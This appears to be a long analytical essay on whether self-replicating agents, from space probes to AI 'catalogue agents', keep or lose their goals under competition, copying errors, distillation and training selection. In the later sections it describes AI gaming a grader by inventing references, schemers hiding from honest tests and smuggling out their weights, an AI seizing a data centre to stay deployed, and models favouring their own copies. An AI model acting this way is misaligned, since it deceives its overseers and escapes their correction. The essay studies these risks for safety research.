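Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents that spread for a purpose might be at almost no competitive disadvantage. He imagined two civilisations near each other that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at nearly top speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start using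 resources for what they valued. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument".

On this plan, the main disadvantage of having a purpose is having to carry a record of it. Each self-replicating probe would already need an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimated that instructions for what to do at the end might add a billionth to this. The rest of the probe, including its factories and its defences against impacts, could weigh orders of magnitude more than its data storage, so he thought the loss of speed might be only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Collisions, exploding stars and uneven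 distances between stars would make far more difference.

The calculation for takeover gives a similar result. Suppose Eudaimonians also make a trillionth fewer copies per generation than Locusts, and probes stop to reproduce as often as once every light-year. Over ten billion light-years, there would be ten billion generations, and the ratio of Locusts to Eudaimonians would rise by about 1%.

This depends on the reachable universe being finite. Because space is expanding, a civilisation can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years, and over that distance the lag stays tiny. Without such a limit, any speed penalty would eventually be too much. After a trillion trillion light-years, a lag of a trillionth would be a trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have closed off almost everything ahead. Shulman also relied on error-correcting codes to keep the instructions intact.

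One reader asked whether the Eudaimonians would send out fewer probes because they would be using resources to make people happy. Shulman answered that they would build probes first and switch later, as extra speed became less useful. Another reader thought that mutants might arise within the advancing front, or that defence against attackers might consume everything a civilisation had won. Shulman replied that interstellar distances favour whoever is already there. A civilisation that expected to lose its territory could also quickly use up its resources on what it valued, but it would have to give up plans that needed trillions of years.

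Robin Hanson agreed with the main point but stressed how much foresight and self-control the plan would need. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gave another reason to expect *c* to be small. If probes have good enough engines, even civilisations that care only slightly about expanding will travel at nearly the speed of light, and those that care most can hardly go faster. Software agents could face a similar limit if hosts released only a few machines a day. An agent that wanted copies more would not increase the number of machines, though it might get them before other agents did.

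Catalogue agents on Earth meet some of Shulman's conditions better than others. A description of the goal takes up a few kilobytes, which is little beside model weights that may fill hundreds of gigabytes. But competition for machines doesn't end, as competition for space would once the last galaxy was claimed, because hosts keep replacing old machines and reassigning others. Agents also cannot defend a machine against the person who owns it. A purposeful lineage might therefore match its rivals for years without reaching a point where it could safely turn to the catalogue.

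### Rivals that burn what they win

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race among colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up its resources, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

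Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and *T* the time between them. The colonists at the very front are those whose strategy achieves

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{N}{A} \geq 1$$

The colonists at the front move as fast as they can without dying out, because any who could keep up and still grow in number could trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. So at the front, on average, only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, and no resources are left for other aims, such as happy lives or catalogues. But Hanson's result covers only how the colonists behave. Those in front could be there because they love being in front, or because they intend to do something else with the territory later.

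Carlsmith thinks some rivals would have an advantage that purposeful agents could not copy. Christiano had proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can usually gain resources the same way their competitors do, and so need not fall behind. A utilitarian, for instance, can compete just as a paperclip-maximizing machine would until it is time to use the resources. As a counterexample, Carlsmith describes an agent that values consuming resources as fast as possible, and so might consume an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip machine would do this, because both want the galaxy for something else. Those two could also agree to slow down, but neither could make that agreement with an agent that values the consumption itself.

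This advantage would be real, but it might hurt a purposeful agent less than it seems. A purposeful agent that calculates correctly refuses to burn a galaxy only when it would lose more by burning it than it could hope to win or save. Refusing may lose it some territory, but by its own standards it still does better than if it had imitated its rival. Early in the race, when a little speed could secure many galaxies, it would burn some too. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do this at first and cut back as the universe filled up.

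Not every terminal drive to spread gives an agent this advantage. An agent that wants as many copies as possible in the long run needs somewhere to run them, so it has almost the same reason to preserve the galaxy as an agent that wants happy people. Only an agent that values speed, or consumption itself, would burn it for so small a gain. Carlsmith admits that searching through all possible values for the ones that would win is a little like cheating. Selection can only favour variants that arise, and these might not. He still expects a general pressure towards valuing useful things such as power for their own sake.

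How much territory changes hands also depends on whether defenders have the advantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and estimated that leaving such rivals unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith was wary of how confident people are about this.

Hanson's 2008 version of the race assumed that defenders have the advantage, because travel uses so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more than it gains. He concluded that colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of resources, at oases far behind the front, to settling down, because selection works only weakly against this. Since the first settlers can hold an oasis indefinitely, their arbitrary preferences would determine what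 most of the colonised region was like long after the race had moved on. Hanson thought there was at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions would apply to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, so this was not a confident forecast.

### Futures that almost nobody would choose

Bostrom's 2004 paper is more pessimistic, mainly because it assumes a larger disadvantage. He imagined people who copy their minds into computers. Some buy in arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives from more efficient specialised modules. Others prefer to do these things themselves, as hobbyists knit their own cardigans, and gradually fall behind. In another scenario, the winners do nothing but repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Bostrom's losers, whom he calls eudaemonic agents, spend resources all along on things they value for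 their own sake, instead of saving that spending until the end as in Shulman's plan.

Bostrom distinguished two ways in which agents that spread for a purpose could lose. Competitors might take their resources until they died out, or they might keep their numbers while their share of the population shrank. Suppose some agents copy themselves to improve a catalogue, and each leaves 1.8 copies while each rival leaves two. As long as there are enough free machines, the number of catalogue agents grows by 80% every generation and the catalogue improves faster than ever, even as these agents become a tiny minority. Bostrom would still call a similar outcome for humanity a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have served better purposes. Hanson is calmer about this outcome. In *On Evolved Values* he tells readers who are content not to win that tendencies like theirs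 will become a declining fraction of future behaviour.

Bostrom did not think this outcome was certain. Eudaemonic agents might gain lasting protection by joining a winning coalition whose members could make permanent commitments. A society could also tax behaviour it did not want selection to favour and subsidise behaviour it did. In the terms used here, a subsidy that restored the lost fraction *c* would stop the takeover. But a society that did this alone would lose ground to societies that spent everything on growth. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. He noted that a singleton could become oppressive and permanent.

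In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent this, as could strong agreements among many parties or a defensive advantage so great that each community could ignore its competitors. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of these.

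Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Those who took up farming copied a successful strategy to get what they already wanted, much as the Eudaimonians would, and had not necessarily come to love farming itself.

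Assadi suggests that competition in space could change what agents value. Agents that use resources for anything except duplicating themselves would gradually lose, until agents whose main goal was reproduction dominated the universe. Other goals would disappear, just as whales lost their feet. Even if someone ended the competition later, the agents left to choose the future would already have different values.

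The comparison with whales' feet is less convincing for a goal that an agent isn't acting on. A foot that a whale no longer uses still creates drag, whereas storing a goal takes very few resources and, on Shulman's estimate, would slow a probe by perhaps a trillionth. Selection can quickly remove agents that keep working on the catalogue, but it has almost no effect on agents that only intend to work on it some day. If those agents lose their goal, decay from disuse is a more likely cause than selection.

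### When the time to act never comes

Shulman's plan depends on postponement. A purposeful agent should spread now and serve its goal later, which works as long as "later" arrives.

Even without competition, an agent can put off its work forever. Suppose a catalogue agent starts with one machine and can double its machines every week. It will have 1,024 machines if it waits ten weeks before cataloguing, and 2,048 if it waits eleven. Whatever date it chooses, waiting another week looks better, but an agent that always waits never writes an entry. Something has to end the waiting, such as a shortage of machines or recordings. In Shulman's race, the waiting ends when there are no more galaxies to reach.

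Endless competition makes the problem worse, because an agent that starts work begins to lose its machines. Suppose the total number of machines is fixed and rivals hold nearly all of them, while purposeful agents hold 1,000. If the purposeful agents spend a fraction *f* of their resources on the catalogue in every generation, their holdings shrink by that fraction each time. The total work they will ever do, in machine-generations, is

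$$1000f\,[1 + (1-f) + (1-f)^2 + \dots] = 1000$$

for any *f* above zero. They can spend everything at once and disappear, or spend 1% at a time and fade away over hundreds of generations. Either way, the catalogue gets as much work as 1,000 machines could do in one generation. If *f* is zero, they keep their machines indefinitely and the catalogue gets nothing.

Waiting can still be sensible if the competition might end. Suppose each generation brings a 1% chance of a permanent truce, after which everyone keeps what they hold. Purposeful agents that had spent nothing on the catalogue would still have their 1,000 machines when the truce came. Those that had spent a tenth of their resources on it in every generation would have about 80 left on average. The agents that waited could then work on the catalogue for as long as the truce lasted.

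Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience, so the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. Among agents built to make a catalogue, those that want a good one this year would be outcompeted by those that want one eventually. Christiano found this encouraging, because he expected people's long-term values to be mostly altruistic. But if the competition never ends, selection keeps favouring agents that are willing to wait longer, and any agent that starts work on its catalogue will be outcompeted by those still waiting.

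Bostrom noted in passing that some eudaemonic agents might survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". He also pointed out that agents who foresee defeat may cut back on what they value before any competitor overtakes them. The outward change could therefore happen within a single generation, before selection has any effect. At generation 50, when no catalogue agent has corrected an entry for a long time, the agents might all have forgotten why they started, or they might all have foreseen defeat and be waiting for a truce.

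While the competition lasted, an observer could not tell from the agents' ordinary behaviour whether they spread for its own sake or for a purpose. In principle, a test could still distinguish the two by cutting the link between copying and the purpose, then checking whether the agents kept copying themselves.

Hanson's settlers suggest another way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. A copy stranded on a machine with no route to any other will leave no copies, whatever it does. Once a purposeful agent was sure of this, it could start work on the catalogue without slowing the spread of its lineage. An agent that spreads for its own sake would still have no reason to open the recordings.

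## How the original goal is kept or lost as copies are made

Agents that put off making a catalogue until the competition ends must still have the goal of making one at that point. Until then, every generation has to pass on the goal without acting on it.

A lineage can lose its original goal through selection or decay. Selection removes the goal if pursuing it reduces how many copies an agent leaves, as work on the catalogue might. Decay happens when copying errors damage the goal without affecting how many copies an agent leaves, so selection doesn't remove the errors. Either process could explain why fish in dark caves lose their sight. Selection could favour blind fish because eyes use energy, or mutations that ruin eyes could build up because they do no harm in the dark.

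A goal can decay even if every agent in the population leaves the same number of descendants. Hanson's prediction, by contrast, holds only if agents that want descendants leave more of them than other agents do.

But an agent that copies itself only for the sake of the catalogue would stop once it no longer cared about it, and its lineage would end there. The goal can decay without ending the lineage only if something else has come to sustain the copying, such as a habit, a standing rule in the memory file, or a different goal that copying also serves.

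### RNA that no longer made viruses

The best-known example of a lineage losing what it no longer needs comes from Sol Spiegelman's laboratory at the University of Illinois. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman used test tubes to copy the RNA that carries the genes of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA must encode the virus's coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. The researchers supplied the enzyme and the raw materials, so the RNA only had to be something the enzyme could copy. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times, gradually cutting the interval to five minutes so that the molecules that finished first would contribute most to the next tube.

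After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th it had lost 83% of its length, and new molecules appeared 15 times as fast as with the original RNA. The shorter length alone would explain only about a sixfold increase in speed, so the researchers thought the RNA had also become better at working with the enzyme.

Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969) state in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* that the first variant they isolated kept 550 of the RNA's roughly 3,600 units. Popular accounts often give more dramatic figures. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* gives a reduction from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations, and a scholarly review, *Viruses and Evolution*, gives a final length of 218. These figures probably come from confusing the experiment's RNA with a different self-copying RNA, 218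 units long, that researchers sequenced later. The 74 counts transfers, not generations. Each transfer carried over only 8% of the mixture, so the RNA had to double between three and four times per transfer to keep up, or about 270 times in all.

Selection caused the shrinking, because a shorter molecule takes less time to copy. The part that the enzyme has to recognise survived. Levisohn and Spiegelman later changed the conditions, for example by giving the RNA very little of one of its four building blocks, or by adding a chemical that slowed copying. They obtained variants that were copied better under each condition and were hardly any shorter. The features a lineage keeps therefore depend on the conditions in which it is copied.

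Sotala argues that minds could lose what people value in the same way, once technology removes the constraints that made those values useful. The RNA is weak evidence for this because it lost the ability to make viruses, rather than a goal of making them. The selective advantage of the loss was also much larger, since the discarded stretches made up most of the molecule, whereas a description of the catalogue agents' goal is a tiny part of what they copy.

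### Programs that lost their copying code

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes software that lost parts of itself. Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra and put a single program of 80 instructions into its memory. The program measured its own length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

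Changing a single bit could make a program treat a point near its middle as its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying procedure. These parasites still multiplied by running their neighbours' copying procedures. In these runs every program received the same processor time, which favoured short ones. The parasites did well until their hosts became scarce, and then most died.

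Ray's parasites lost the ability to copy themselves but kept spreading, because a lineage can lose any function that its surroundings supply. Almost the reverse happened to the catalogue agents, which kept only their ability to copy.

When Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, so that being short brought no general advantage, they stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. Two communities died out after their programs grew even longer, probably because the error rate had stayed the same and programs that long could no longer produce accurate copies.

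A commenter on Sotala's essay pointed out that Tierra's programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so they had no values to lose. Ray also had to introduce the copying errors on purpose, by having his system flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ordinary computers copy far more accurately, and Ray noted that a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program. So Tierra doesn't show how often a real agent's copies would lose a goal, and neither does the RNA.

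### The arithmetic of an unused goal

Let *u* be the chance that a copy loses an unused goal in one generation. If the loss doesn't affect how many copies an agent leaves, and no lineage regains a lost goal, the share of lineages that still have the goal after *t* generations is

$$(1-u)^t \approx e^{-ut}$$

| Chance of loss per generation | Still have the goal after 1,000 generations | After 1 million | After 10 billion |
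|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Almost all | 99.9999% | 99% |

If each copying had a 0.1% chance of losing the goal and there were one generation a day, nearly two thirds of lineages would lose the goal in under three years. If the chance were one in a billion, nearly all of them would still have it after that time.

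Shulman's Eudaimonians might go through ten billion generations, and a competitive disadvantage of one part in a trillion would hardly matter to them. But if one copy in a billion lost its instructions about what to do at the end, only about one lineage in 22,000 would still have them by then. The plan therefore depends even more on extremely accurate copying than on speed.

A lineage that loses its original goal could still have reason to copy itself. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a similar point about training. Suppose a model wants to make paperclips and performs well in training only so that it can make them later. It would perform equally well if it wanted staples, so training doesn't favor paperclips over staples, and the content of the goal is free to "float around". Similarly, a catalogue agent's descendants might come to want accurate maps of rivers,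 and would have just as much reason to copy themselves as before.

Decay can therefore remove the original goal without replacing it with a terminal drive to spread. If one in a hundred damaged goals turned into such a drive, only about 1% of agents would have it once every agent had forgotten the catalogue. Selection could later raise that share, since agents whose new goal ran out of work would stop copying themselves, but the drive would then need an advantage to become common.

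### Checking the copies

An agent that cares about its goal has good reason to ensure its copies share it, and digital copying makes this easy. The agent can compute a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of a file changes, and compare the copy's checksum with its own. It can also store its goal in three places and use the version that at least two of them agree on. If each stored version has an independent 0.1% chance of damage per generation, and the agent repairs any damage before copying again, the chance that two or more are damaged in the same generation is about three in a million. After 1,000 generations, 99.7% of lineages would still have the goal, compared with 37% if each agent stored it only once.

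An agent can also make copying depend on the goal, for example by writing an installer that activates a new copy only if it passes a cataloguing test. Suppose copies that have lost the goal fail often enough to leave a fraction *s* fewer descendants. If *u* is the chance that a new copy loses the goal, their share of the population rises only to *u*/*s*. With *u* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.1, that is 1%. Even a mediocre test could therefore protect the cataloguing goal indefinitely, if the test itself survived. But copies that skipped it would save time, so selection might remove it. A test of skill would also pass copies that could do the work but no longer had the goal of cataloguing.

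Carlsmith considers a more extreme version, in which a model sets itself up to fail in training if its goal ever changes. He thinks this would be hard for any model that wasn't wildly superhuman, partly because training could remove that policy.

An agent's view of what it is also affects what it protects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its goal or its whole family of models, without mentioning any wishes or plans. Models taught that "I" meant their family became more likely to reject a plan to end the family, but less likely, by at least 17 percentage points, to reject a plan to replace their goal. In 42% of cases, they also approved an extra copy of themselves that would do nothing for the task, compared with 15% for the original models.

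An agent like this might carefully protect its lineage while neglecting the catalogue. However, models taught to think of themselves as their goal were still willing to multiply, approving the useless copy 43% of the time. All these figures come from multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and none of the models had a chance to copy anything.

### Inheritance through training

Checksums can verify a copy only when it is supposed to be identical to the original. Fine-tuning is meant to change the weights, so the checksums will not match, and the agent has to judge from the copy's behaviour whether its goal has survived.

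Distillation is even less exact. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that the student can learn things nobody deliberately put into those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that doesn't consist only of numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it is the cat.

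*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it like cats. Removing the shift from the teacher largely prevented the transfer.

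Researchers can't yet predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. A liking for cats passed best with a smaller add-on, a liking for eagles passed best with a larger one, and a liking for dolphins did not pass. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They therefore consider the effect fragile, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates it in seven new tasks and treats it as general. Transfer is usually strongest when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

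A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that they passed mostly within groups of similar colours. Some teachers strengthened a different preference in their students more than their own. If goals behaved like this, a catalogue agent's student might care about languages in general but not about endangered ones, and its own student might care about something even further from the original goal.

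Filtering the training data would not reliably stop hidden traits from reaching a student model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these traits can survive paraphrasing and can even pass through text whose content contradicts them. A tendency to acquire machines could in principle reach a student through ordinary catalogue entries.

### Ten generations of owls

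Most of these experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued for ten generations. They trained teachers to prefer owls, then trained each new generation only on numbers produced by the previous generation, always starting from a fresh copy of the original model. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Students mentioned them in 56% of answers in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

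After the first step, the rate fell by about 14% of its value per generation at first and by about 7% later. This is far faster than a loss of 0.1%, but much slower than one might expect from a message made up only of numbers. The researchers can't say whether the rate would reach zero. They chose two of their three teachers because those produced plenty of usable numbers, so other lineages might lose the trait sooner.

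The trait could also be present without affecting the answers. The researchers had trained and tested the students with a short standing instruction at the start of each conversation. When they removed it, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, although measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. Adding the students' shift to the original model made it mention owls in about a fifth of its answers, even without the instruction. An institute that tested its agents under unusual conditions could wrongly conclude that they had lost a motive.

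Decay is also the more common result when models pass on a trait openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits and repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' answers. One trait, a mystical, effusive manner much like that of the spiral personas, lasted for at least 20 rounds with enough training data but didn't get stronger. When the training used longer documents instead of answers, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Models usually became less coherent as their traits grew stronger, and one that was meant to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

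The exception was a method in which each round trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round started from the previous round's weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round started from the original model instead. The growth belongs to the second term of the Price equation, because no variant left more copies than any other. A slight interest in spreading could grow in the same way, without selection.

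A liking for owls is much simpler than a goal that guides years of work, and a complex goal might decay faster because more of it can be copied wrongly. On the other hand, an agent that cared about its goal would explain it to its successors and test whether they had understood, rather than train them on lists of numbers.

### Merged models and edited notes

Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. If this also averaged the strength of a goal, merging an agent that had the goal with one that lacked it would halve its strength, and ten such merges would leave about a thousandth. Real models may not follow this pattern. Vo and colleagues leave open whether hidden traits would fade, interfere or reinforce one another when a model learns from many sources at once.

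A goal kept in a memory file can be lost more simply. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes language models as inferring their objectives anew from the latest prompt, so a goal that exists only in a file is lost if the words are deleted. Suppose a catalogue agent's file contains "Get more machines, because forty archives are still unread." An agent that is short of space might cut this to "Get more machines." Its copies would do the same things the next day, and nobody would notice the difference until there were no archives left to read. If the agent had instead deleted the instructions for installing a copy, the lineage would have ended. An agent can also inherit drift from the record of an earlier agent's behaviour, even if nobody has edited the goal.

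Error correction doesn't help here, because it would preserve the shortened sentence. The lineage would have to protect the original wording from edits by its own agents and make sure that later models interpreted it as the first one did.

### A million years of stacking bricks

Even an agent that never makes a faulty copy might lose its goal by working only on the means. Carlsmith imagines that he is a long-lived altruist with no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers him billions of dollars, to spend as he likes, if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout that time, a machine adjusts his brain to make whatever he did more likely when he stacks better than expected and less likely when he stacks worse.

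Carlsmith doubts that stacking as well as he can would preserve his altruism. The argument that it would is that he would already be trying to do exactly what the machine rewards, so the machine could improve only his skill and would leave his motives unchanged. This assumes that a mind keeps its goals separate from its skills, but habits of attention, tastes and impulses may belong to both. He thinks he might well come to love the intricacies of good stacking and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick.

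Carlsmith is less sure how much of the altruism would be left. In a second example, an animal rights activist works at a factory farm for decades, attached to the same kind of machine, to donate the earnings. Carlsmith suspects that the activist would become less sensitive to the animals nearby, but he can imagine enough of the old concern surviving that the activist would still give the money to animal charities. The result may depend on how strictly the training removes whatever doesn't help performance. He would expect strict training to cause large changes, ending in something like an obsession with bricks.

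Catalogue agents that spent many generations acquiring machines would be in a similar position if they kept learning and passed on what they learned, but not if their weights were fixed.

The obvious remedy is for the agents to keep doing a little cataloguing. They would then make fewer copies, so selection would act against the goal, but the reduction could be small. If cataloguing slows growth by a thousandth, rivals that skip it and start at one in a million need about 13,800 generations to become as numerous. By contrast, a goal that is never acted on, with a 0.1% chance of loss per generation, would disappear from half of all lineages after about 700. On these figures the agents should keep cataloguing, though nobody knows whether so little practice would preserve the motive.

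## Selection of motives in the training and choice of AI models

Developers train today's models much as the machine in Carlsmith's story trained the brick-stacker. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to high scores. Developers then test the trained model and decide whether to release it. Both stages select among motives, even though the models do not reproduce. Either stage could in principle favour an AI that values its own continuation or wants to multiply.

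### How a motive affects its own chances

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research offer a way to predict which motives will survive this process. In their model, cognitive patterns compete for influence. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that affects what it does, and its influence is the extent to which the AI would act differently without it. A pattern gains influence by being selected. A motive is a pattern that pushes the AI towards actions it expects to bring about some result. This definition includes even a drive to give every opening bracket a closing one.

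The first step is to draw a diagram of what causes selection and what selection causes. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly another model rates it, and the two scores add up to its reward. Reward strengthens the patterns that led to it, so they still influence the AI in deployment. That influence has further effects. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might use its position to gain power, then use that power to make paperclips.

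The next step is to find a motive's target on the diagram and work out what a competent agent with that target would do. The motive's fitness is how much those actions increase the motive's influence in deployment. The target may come after selection, as with an agent that scores well today so that it can make paperclips later.

Suppose the linguistics institute trains its catalogue agents with an automatic grader that gives full marks to any entry with three references, real or invented. For one language in ten, only two real sources exist. An agent that wants every entry it writes to be accurate loses marks on those languages, while an agent that wants marks invents a third source. An agent that wants thousands of copies of itself next year also invents one if it realises that low marks would prevent the copying. An agent that cares about the catalogue in the long run might do the same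 and plan to correct the entry later. Training therefore selects against the honesty the institute intended and does not distinguish between the other three motives.

A motive's fitness can also depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent that wants a high number in the score log might edit the log, but that would not strengthen the motive, because training uses the original score. If the agent cannot edit the log, it has to write entries that score well, and training then strengthens the motive.

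Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that could be as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers want selection itself, or something that closely causes it, such as reward. Schemers want something that selection would make possible, so they seek selection as a means. The third, which they call a kludge, is a patchwork of narrower aims and habits that together score well in every training situation. A catalogue agent with a kludge might simply like lists of three references and dislike blank fields.

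### Breaking the tie

An agent that wants to be selected as an end in itself and one that wants it for the catalogue's sake will both do whatever scores highest. If they are equally good at it, they get the same reward, and selection favours neither.

A motive can also become more common without being useful, if it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to measurable patterns of activity, called features, inside a small language model. The researchers trained the model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They measured the features in one layer and let training change only later layers, so that a given text would always produce the same measurements. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became more common in the model's output, while those that accompanied wrong answers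 became less common. Most of the change came in the first three to five of 20 training steps. These features are much simpler than motives, but an interest in multiplying could in principle spread in the same way.

When motives are equally fit, Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences on what a network learns, which they compare to prior probabilities in Bayesian reasoning. One is speed. An agent that wants selection for its own sake can skip working out why selection would serve some further goal. A kludge may be faster still, because habits need hardly any reasoning. A reader objected that speed is part of fitness, since slowness matters only if it lowers the reward. Mallen agreed in part, but pointed out that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the length of reasoning it can complete in a single pass, whatever the reward.

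Training may also favor simpler motives. One goal that applies everywhere could take up less of the network than hundreds of habits. A schemer needs an extra rule to seek selection only while that serves its goal. If training never exercises that rule, it may weaken.

One argument for expecting schemers rather than fitness-seekers is that an AI could have a vast number of long-term goals that would give it reason to seek selection, but there are only a few ways to want selection itself. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the goals may not be equally easy to learn. If a thousand long-term goals are each a thousandth as likely to arise as fitness-seeking, schemers and fitness-seekers are equally likely overall. Another reader similarly objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Mallen knew of hardly any recent research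 on how strong these influences are.

### What developers' tests leave behind

Testing can select between motives in a different way. *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards. An influence-seeker, which wants to keep affecting what the AI does in deployment, should refuse so as not to reveal itself, and so should a schemer.

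Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 60 have the motive the developers intended, 30 seek reward and 10 seek influence. A test that catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the influence-seekers leaves 60 models with the intended motive, 3 reward-seekers and 10 influence-seekers. The test is well worth running, because it cuts the share of models with an unintended motive from 40% to 18%. But influence-seekers now make up more than three quarters of that group, up from a quarter. If the developers then adjust their training until no model fails the test, they may produce more models that have learned to pass it. Mallen also doubts that an AI would believe the offer, since developers could easily be lying.

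### Wanting influence and wanting copies

While developers control copying, an agent that wants copies of itself for their own sake is a schemer by Mallen and Shlegeris's definition. A company makes many copies of a model only after it has passed training and testing, so on their diagram copies are a consequence of selection, like paperclips. The agent has to reason that good scores now will lead to copies later, just as a catalogue agent has to reason that they will lead to a better catalogue. Speed and simplicity would favour a terminal drive to spread over spreading as a means if the two corresponded to fitness-seeking and scheming. But under developer control, wanting copies is one long-term goal among very many, with no obvious advantage over the rest.

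A motive's influence within a model also differs from the number of copies of that model. Suppose one motive determines 90% of the choices of a model that runs on ten machines, and another determines 10% of the choices of a model that runs on 1,000. The first has more influence within its model, but the second determines about eleven times as many choices overall. Which model runs on more machines depends mainly on what customers want.

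Most fitness-seekers would also have little reason to copy themselves. An agent that wants reward for its current task gains nothing from a copy that earns its own reward. An influence-seeker would probably avoid unauthorised copying, because the company might stop deploying it if it were caught. Mallen and Shlegeris think schemers have more reason to take such risks, for example by smuggling out their own weights, since deployment is only one way for them to get what they want.

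Influence-seeking could still lead towards spreading. *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI that is already in use, faces no further training and has about as much influence as it can get in the near term. Since its desire for near-term influence is mostly satisfied, even a slight concern for its influence in later years could start to guide its choices. It might then try to take over the data centre, or more, to make sure it stayed in use. It would want copies of itself only if they helped it keep its position.

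Mallen and Shlegeris's model leaves out reflection, in which an AI considers and revises its own motives. A reader who otherwise recommended the model expected reflection to be one of the main influences on what powerful AIs want. In May 2026 Mallen agreed and added that it might be the dominant one. Mallen still considers the model useful, because motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in deployment.

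Reflection might not favour fitness-seeking. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that an AI which mainly wants immediate reward but cares slightly about something long-term may end up pursuing the long-term goal, because wanting immediate reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. The idea of reward may also give little guidance to an AI that controls its own grader. Whether the AI ended up wanting a catalogue or copies would depend on which long-term goals it started with. Mallen also expects that once AIs can work coherently for long enough, they will pick up motives from one another, as people do from their culture.

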